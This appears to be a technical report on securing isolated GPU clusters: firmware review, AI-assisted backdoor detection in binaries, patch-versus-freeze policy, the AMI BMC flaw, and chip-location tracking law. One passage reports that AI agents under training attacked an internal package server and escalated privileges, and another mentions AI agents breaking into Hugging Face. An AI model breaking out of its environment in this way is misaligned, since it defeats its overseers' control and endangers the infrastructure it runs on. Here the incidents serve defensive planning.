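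According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, S.A.F.E. confirms that a competent review took place, but it does not define a pass and leaves buyers to interpret the findings. A companion document, S.O.L.I.D., added a list of requirements in January 2026. Every device needs rollback protection, firmware signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, and firmware measurements for attestation. Accelerators must also meet requirements for memory and a root of trust, and network cards must meet requirements for networking. The article's list has no separate class for BMCs, though servers must meet requirements for the whole platform. If a device falls short of a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway.

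The article promotes a review service from Keysight, a maker of test equipment, and names no GPU, network card or BMC that has been reviewed. An operator should therefore check that the published reports cover its exact device and firmware version before relying on the programme.

The article advises vendors to arrange a review early, fix the flaws it finds and then obtain a "minimal, clean short form report". This is good engineering, but the final report may not show how many flaws the reviewer found. The hash does not prove binary equivalence, and that proof was also missing at Britain's Huawei centre.

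### AI models that read machine code

Reverse engineering is slow, skilled work, so AI models that can do it would let an operator check more code. In February 2026, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues tested whether models can find backdoors in binaries (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*). They planted backdoors in open-source network programs, compiled the programs and removed the symbol names. They then gave AI models the binaries and free reverse-engineering tools such as Ghidra. In most tasks, the model had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor.

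Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, succeeded in 49% of the tasks. Its predecessor completed one task in five minutes. It found that a web server's library could run system commands, traced this to a function that carried out instructions hidden in web requests, and confirmed that the server used it.

In another case, Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a system command, but decided this was a normal feature of the program. It never checked the source of the command, which was a message that anyone on the network could send. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake and described a backdoor in code that did not exist.

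Across all the models, 28% of the checks on clean binaries produced a false alarm, but the rate varied by model. In the full ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors with 17% false alarms, while a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms. Suppose an operator scans 1,000 binaries and one contains a backdoor. At Gemini's rates, the operator would have about 170 false alarms to investigate and a roughly even chance that the scan had flagged the real backdoor.

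Developers have released much stronger models since, so today's rates are probably higher. But the backdoors were deliberately simple, the programs were far smaller than cuBLAS, and none of them was firmware.

More recent work suggests rapid progress. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model could reverse-engineer exploits for closed-source software. Penligent, a security company, says the model first rebuilds plausible source code from the binary, then searches both for flaws. QuixiAI's unofficial driver was also a product of AI-assisted reverse engineering. Penligent notes that Anthropic's strongest public results involve memory errors, for which a program can check whether a reported bug is real. Operators have no such program for backdoors.

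Anthropic gives software companies early access to its models for security work through Project Glasswing. In an update, Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (August 2026), Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt of SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, looked for the same effect in public records and mostly did not find it. They counted the vulnerabilities published each quarter for NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch and two other widely used programs, and saw no significant change. The counts did rise for members of Project Glasswing, who may have an incentive to advertise their fixes, and for NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software as a whole. Nanos and colleagues think the most likely cause of the second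 rise is that companies are writing and using much more of this software. They add that people may even be using AI to introduce new bugs.

Both accounts could be right. Anthropic chose its examples from companies using its model on their own products, and published counts can lag behind discoveries or miss them. Neither set of figures measures how well an outsider can examine a closed binary, so the benchmark is more relevant to an operator despite its age.

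The operators of an isolated cluster are well placed to try this, because they have the GPUs to run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, and the vendor's binaries never have to leave the site. Such a model may also be less likely to refuse. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face said that Claude models refused to assist its investigation and that it used the open GLM-5.2 instead. Nanos and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face may have had a commercial reason to say so, since open models are its business.

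### Why a backdoor is harder to rule out

One working example proves that a flaw exists, but proving that a binary has no backdoor requires accounting for everything the code could do with any input. Yang and colleagues note that when testing finds nothing, that does not show that nothing is there.

Suppose a backdoor opens only for a secret 64-bit number, one of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. A thousand GPUs, each trying ten numbers a second, would need about 29 million years on average to find it. Tracking which code each input reaches would help little if the program checks the whole number in one step.

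Random tests are much better at ruling out accidental faults than deliberate backdoors. If *n* random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 110,813 tests, that would be roughly one in 37,000. But the bound applies only to inputs like those tested, and an attacker would pick a trigger that a tester is unlikely to try.

The same problem limits what an operator can conclude from a clean analysis. Let *p* be the operator's estimate, beforehand, of the chance that a binary contains a backdoor, and let *d* be the chance that the analysis would find it. If the analysis never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the estimate falls to

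*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If *p* is 5% and *d* is 46%, the benchmark's detection rate, the estimate falls to 2.8%. A capable state agency would hide a backdoor far better than the benchmark's designers did. If the analysis had only a 5% chance of finding it, the estimate would fall only from 5% to 4.8%.

A backdoor can also look like a mistake. The memory error in AMI's login code would have been as useful to an attacker as a deliberate backdoor. There is no sign that AMI put it there on purpose, but nobody could have told from the binary alone. Intent matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to trust a vendor, as in the H20 dispute, but less to an operator, who would make the same repair either way.

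### What would narrow the gap

One promising approach is to prove that a closed program does the same thing as a readable one, which avoids having to search the closed program for every possible fault. Yang and colleagues wrote a checker that does this for some GPU programs. Without running the two compiled programs, it works out the exact sequence of additions and multiplications behind each result. It treats the programs as equivalent only if these sequences match, and it counts anything it cannot analyze as a difference. Among 51,152 compiled versions on the GB300, tests on the hardware confirmed every match the checker had certified. The NVIDIA version is about 2,500 lines of Python plus a parser, short enough for a person to review.

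The checker reads PTX, a text form that NVIDIA's closed assembler, ptxas, turns into machine code. To check a finished cuBLAS binary, it would have to read the machine code itself, and NVIDIA publishes only brief descriptions of those instructions. NVIDIA could help by fully documenting the instructions, the 1,042 registers and the unexplained driver commands. It could also publish its firmware unencrypted, which would let researchers disassemble it. The GPU would still reject altered versions, because the signature check does not depend on secrecy. NVIDIA would presumably object that attackers and competitors could also disassemble the firmware.

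For some libraries, an operator may find it easier to replace the closed code than to prove anything about it. On large multiplications, Yang and colleagues' Triton version ran at 56% to 93% of the speed of cuBLAS. When it merged the multiplication with the operation that follows, as AI software often does, it ran at 95% to 168% of the speed of cuBLAS with a separate second step. For DeepSeek-V4, the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library to get identical results from run to run. An operator who did the same would still depend on ptxas, the user-space driver and the GPU's firmware.

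## Should an isolated cluster keep patching or freeze its versions?

Operators who depend on closed firmware and drivers also have to decide how often to update them. They can install every security release, or they can find a set of versions that works and keep using it, perhaps for the life of the hardware.

Freezing makes more sense in an isolated cluster than in an ordinary office. Each release contains new code that the operator can't read, and anyone who has broken into the vendor since the last release may have added to it. The versions already installed have run the operator's jobs for months, so staff know their faults. Some updates are hard to reverse. For example, NVIDIA does not support downgrading HGX Hopper firmware. Other updates don't fully fix the problem, as when Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes for its signature check.

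Waiting also gives other people time to find a bad release. The xz backdoor became public about five weeks after the first release that contained it, so a site that waited 90 days before installing anything would have avoided it. It could still have installed the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for six months after the last affected update. Delaying updates does not protect a cluster against a backdoor in the first version it received.

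The argument for patching is that once a flaw becomes public, anyone inside the cluster can look up how a frozen version fails, and the list of known flaws only gets longer. Nanos and colleagues argue that open-weight AI models have made it trivial to turn a published description into a working attack. They tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs, using current AI models and public descriptions of flaws, some more than three years old. On some shared servers, they broke out of containers and virtual machines and gained full administrator rights. These clusters were not isolated, but the attacks started from an ordinary customer's account, so someone with an account on an isolated cluster could attempt similar attacks.

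The insider may also be an AI agent. According to Nanos and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was training in 2026 had no internet access, so they attacked the internal server that supplied their software packages. An isolated cluster usually needs a similar server. The agents later gained higher privileges through a Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI described as public and recent. Nanos and colleagues guess that this flaw was one published on 23 May, 46 days before the agents began their last campaign on 8 July. If that is right, a site that imports updates every 91 days would have had about a 50% chance of still lacking the fix on 8 July, even if its Linux distributor had released it immediately.

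### The AMI flaw and a quarterly schedule

On 11 March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's BMC software with a severity of 10 out of 10. The software accepts commands through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, and skips the login for requests from the BMC's own host. It identified the source of a request from details the sender could change, so an attacker could pose as the host and get full control without a password.

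According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, the attacker could then restart servers endlessly or damage hardware by raising its voltage. On 25 June, 106 days after disclosure, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, making it the first BMC flaw on the list. NIST records a binding deadline of 16 July, which gave US civilian agencies three weeks to apply the fix. The directive that sets these deadlines also covers systems that do not face the internet.

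According to Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025), AMI fixed the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5. Most operators could not install these directly, because server makers build their own firmware from AMI's package. For a site that imports updates on a schedule, the exposure after disclosure is

*f* + *w* + *t* days,

where *f* is the server maker's delay, *w* is the wait for the next import, and *t* is the time to test and install. With quarterly imports, *w* is anywhere from 0 to 91 days. If *t* is 14 days and import dates are spread evenly over the quarter, the results are as follows.

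| Server maker's delay | Shortest exposure | Average | Longest | Sites still exposed on day 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 60 days | 105 days | None |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 135 days | 32% |
| 60 days | 74 days | 120 days | 165 days | 65% |

A site that patches quarterly could therefore have finished just before CISA's announcement, but only if its server maker released the fix promptly. Attacks may also have begun well before CISA listed the flaw, so the 106 days were not a safe period. A site that froze its firmware for three years from the day of disclosure would have been exposed for 1,095 days.

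How much this matters depends on who can reach the BMC.

| Attacker | Can they reach the flaw in an isolated cluster? |
|---|---|
| Someone on the internet | Not directly; they would have to get malware carried in |
| Someone who plugs a laptop into the management network | Yes, unless the switches block it |
| Malware on another server's BMC | Yes, if the BMCs can reach one another |
| Malware with administrator rights on the host | Yes, if the internal Redfish link between host and BMC is on |
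| An ordinary training job | Only if it can reach the management network or the internal link |

Most of these routes depend on settings the operator controls. If the switches let each BMC communicate only with the management station, and staff turn off the internal link where the board allows it, an attacker would first have to take over the station. An operator who has done both can reasonably wait for the next quarterly import, but one who hasn't should bring the fix in early. Nanos and colleagues found that open BMC networks were among the common mistakes at professional GPU companies.

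### One fix can replace most of the driver

Operators often can't apply a single fix to a GPU server, because the kernel modules, GSP firmware and user-space driver normally have to come from the same release. On eight-GPU servers with switches between the GPUs, the program that sets up those switches, Fabric Manager, normally has to come from that release too.

CUDA is less strict. A new driver runs programs built with older versions of CUDA, so operators seldom have to rebuild their software after updating the driver. Updating CUDA without the driver is harder, because each major version has a minimum driver version (525 for CUDA 12 and 580 for CUDA 13). NVIDIA offers a compatibility package for data-centre GPUs that lets newer CUDA programs run on some older drivers, but it leaves the old kernel modules and GSP firmware in place, along with any flaws in them.

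Suppose an operator froze its cluster on driver 535 in 2023. NVIDIA supported that series until June 2026. If a serious flaw in the GSP firmware becomes public that December, the operator has to move to a newer series, such as 580, to get a fix. The move replaces the firmware, kernel modules, user-space driver and Fabric Manager. If the cluster uses confidential mode, staff also need new reference manifests and may need a new VBIOS. Testing these changes could take weeks, even if the fix itself is only a few lines.

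A long-term driver series avoids some of this work. NVIDIA supports its ordinary production series for one year and its long-term series for three, with security and bug fixes but few new features. Each fix still replaces the whole driver, but it changes much less code than a move to a new series. For most isolated clusters, this is probably the best compromise between patching and freezing. The operator should plan the move to the next series before the three years run out, to avoid making it during an emergency.

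Support for the hardware ends too. In January 2025, NVIDIA announced with CUDA 12.8 that it would stop developing CUDA for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, and CUDA 13.0 dropped all three that August. The V100, a Volta GPU, therefore can't use a CUDA toolkit later than the 12 series, and its last driver series, 580, is due to receive security fixes until 2028. After that, the owner of an isolated V100 cluster will have to freeze its driver and toolkit versions. Because NVIDIA will no longer fix the closed driver the machines need, the owner can keep them useful by limiting who can run code on them.

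### What an operator can learn from a GSP fault

NVIDIA's driver records GPU errors in the server's system log under numbers called Xids. Xid 119 means the kernel module's request to the GSP timed out. Xid 120 means the GSP reported an error. Both matter when deciding whether to update, because a new driver may fix or introduce the fault.

Staff can narrow down the cause of a fault without reading the firmware. The log entry for a timeout identifies the GPU, the time and the request that went unanswered. Earlier entries may show a memory error or a lost connection to the card. If staff move the card to another server and the fault recurs there, the hardware is the likely cause. If the fault appears on many cards soon after an update, the firmware is more likely. If it appears only during one kind of job, that job may be triggering it.

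None of these tests shows what the GSP was doing when it stopped. The GSP keeps a log, but it is encoded, and the operator needs NVIDIA's help to interpret it. The operator can switch the GSP off to see whether the fault disappears, but only on some older GPUs with the closed kernel modules.

The operator can also compare two driver versions by updating half the servers and counting faults. Suppose that after a month the new version has had one GSP fault and the old version four. Even if the versions were equally reliable, chance would give a result at least this favourable to the new one 19% of the time. If the counts after three months are 3 and 12, that probability falls below 2%. A cluster with few faults may therefore need three months to tell whether an update helped.

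If the comparison points to the firmware, only NVIDIA can fix it. The operator can return to the previous version, avoid the job that triggers the fault, or send the logs out and wait for a new release. The last option is not available to an operator who has decided never to update.

### Hearing about flaws early

NVIDIA runs an embargo programme that tells members about flaws before it publishes them. Nanos and colleagues recommend it to GPU rental companies, which can use the time to prepare patches for the day of disclosure. An isolated operator could benefit even more, because it needs time to schedule a transfer and free a test server. With two weeks' notice, staff could do both before the fixed driver appears. The recommendation is for companies that serve many customers, so a bank or ministry with one cluster should ask NVIDIA, or its server maker, whether it can join.

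The same article contains an argument that such programmes no longer matter. If one researcher uses a new AI model to find a flaw, others with the same model have probably found it too. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, put it this way: "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret." Attackers might then know about such a flaw before the members do.

That makes the programme less secret but no less useful for planning. An operator who learns of a flaw two weeks early is better off even if some attackers already know about it. The argument also applies best to open-source software such as Linux, which any model can read. NVIDIA's firmware is closed and partly encrypted, so fewer people are likely to find the same flaw independently. However, an operator that joins the programme receives details of unpatched flaws in its own cluster and has to keep them from the insiders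 who could use them.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement

Whether or not it freezes its versions, an isolated cluster outside the United States may come under pressure to stay in contact with NVIDIA or the American government because of chip smuggling. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

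Three days before the hearing, on 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for monitoring GPUs. Neoclouds are cloud companies that rent out GPU capacity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). NVIDIA says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

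A year earlier, NVIDIA had introduced the same service as optional and said that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware. The new requirement makes the service mandatory for the companies it covers. This is consistent with the claim about hardware, because Fleet Intelligence is software that the customer installs.

The agent, the program that runs on each server, is open source. NVIDIA says it only reads data and cannot change the server's settings. It streams data about the GPUs to NVIDIA's cloud. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, it also sends attestation evidence to NVIDIA's remote service, which checks it daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs but does not attest them, so its proof of identity is weaker for an H100. Fleet Intelligence estimates a GPU's location from server data and the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging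 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

All of this needs a connection. NVIDIA gives no start date for the requirement and no exemption for isolated sites. The requirement does not appear to cover a bank or government agency that owns its cluster and rents none of it out, since such an owner is not a neocloud. A customer that rents an isolated cluster from a neocloud outside the United States could be affected through its supplier.

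One possible solution is the offline mode described in NVIDIA's *Usage*, a page of the agent's manual. On servers without network access, the agent saves its data to local files, which staff could carry out. These files would help with the GSP faults described above, because the agent records Xid errors. But they would be poor evidence of location, since an isolated server cannot exchange timed messages with an outside computer and staff could edit the files on the way. The manual does not specify whether NVIDIA would accept them. Anyone renting such a cluster should get an answer in writing, and could offer an inspection instead, since NVIDIA says it will continue to check in person that products are still at the customer's site.

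Buyers may agree to install the tool even where NVIDIA does not require it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at an American reseller with customers in Malaysia who would gladly promise to install it if that helped them get approval for GPUs.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Bill Foster and others introduced in 2025, would put location checks into law. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that a House committee approved in March could require on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. "Attestation" here means a company's signed statement that it still has its chips, not a GPU's report on its firmware.

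In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* to the annual defence bill. It would cover AI data-centre chips that are exported, or transferred within a foreign country, and exempt chips in the United States. The Commerce Department could choose different methods for different regions and companies.

| Method in the June text | What it involves | Does it work for an isolated cluster? |
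|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | Yes, if the operator admits the inspectors |
| Company statement | An American company, its subsidiary or another firm the department considers reliable confirms that it has every chip | Yes, if the operator or its supplier qualifies |
| Location ping | The chip answers a message from a trusted server at a known place | No, because it needs a live connection |

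A location ping uses the speed of light to put an upper limit on a chip's distance from a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers the server's message within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem closer only by placing a device near the server that can answer for the chip. Messages have to travel in both directions, so a data diode would block the check.

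An isolated GPU would not respond to a ping, so from outside it would look the same as a disconnected smuggled GPU. Under the June text, the department could require companies to report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Isolated sites would therefore need to agree in advance to use one of the other two methods. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining pings with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, which would suit isolated operators. It warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

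People who know the technology disagree about whether pings are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. The Fleet Intelligence requirement makes Foster's account more believable, because NVIDIA is now promising to verify locations itself.

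The bill was not yet law on 4 December, but Faisal reports that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the defence bill. The final text may differ from the June version. That version would apply when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so it would probably not force the owner of an existing cluster to install new firmware. It would not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, but it would not ban one either.

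Foster's stricter plan for 2027 would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would verify the licence before the chip could connect. The licence might need periodic renewal, in which case an isolated operator could no longer freeze its cluster and leave it alone.

### Deciding by component

A single policy for the whole cluster would patch some components too often and others too rarely. A simple comparison helps with each one. Suppose a fix is available now, and the next scheduled update, which will include it, is *T* months away. Let *a* be the chance per month that someone inside exploits the flaw, and *L* the loss if they do. Let *b* be the chance that an extra update goes wrong, *M* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of installing it. Patching early is worthwhile if

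*aLT* > *bM* + *C*.

Suppose a BMC flaw has a 0.2% chance of being exploited each month, and exploitation would cost $20 million. Each month of waiting then costs $40,000 on average. An extra update costs $20,000 in staff time and has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, for an average total cost of $30,000. The operator should patch early if the next scheduled update is more than about three weeks away. Blocking access to the BMC lowers the chance of exploitation, so the operator can wait longer.

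For most isolated clusters, this reasoning leads to something like the following schedule.

| Component | Normal schedule | Patch early if |
|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | Every quarter | Someone can get in without a password and the operator cannot block the route |
| UEFI firmware | Once or twice a year | A flaw lets an intruder bypass Secure Boot, or a certificate is missing |
| Linux kernel and NVIDIA's kernel modules | Every quarter | An ordinary user or job can gain administrator rights |
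| GSP firmware and user-space driver | Every quarter, within a long-term series | One job can reach another's data, or results may be wrong |
| CUDA libraries | Frozen until a project ends | The library opens files from outside, such as images |
| NIC firmware | Once a year | Another server can attack the card over the network |

Staff should avoid changing any of these components during a long training run unless a flaw meets the condition in the last column. For the kernel modules, patching the published source may be enough.

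The value of *a* is the weakest part of this schedule. CISA's list includes flaws that attackers have exploited somewhere, but not how often they did so from inside an isolated network. Isolated sites rarely publish their incidents. To estimate *a*, an industry body would need to collect reports from many isolated sites without naming them. Each report should give the component, the date the flaw became public, the date the site installed the fix, and where the attacker started. Sites with no incidents would have to report too, or the estimate would be too high.

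The value of *b* is easier to find, because every operator can count the updates it installs, the number that fail and the hours it loses. Records from a few dozen clusters over two years would probably show whether 2% of BMC updates fail.

Such data could change the schedule. If sites with unpatched BMC flaws reported 300 site-years without a single exploitation, the true rate would probably be below 1% a year, compared with 2.4% in the example. An operator with the same costs could wait nearly two months instead of three weeks for the next scheduled update. This assumes the sites would have noticed an attack, but an implant in a BMC can be very hard to notice.
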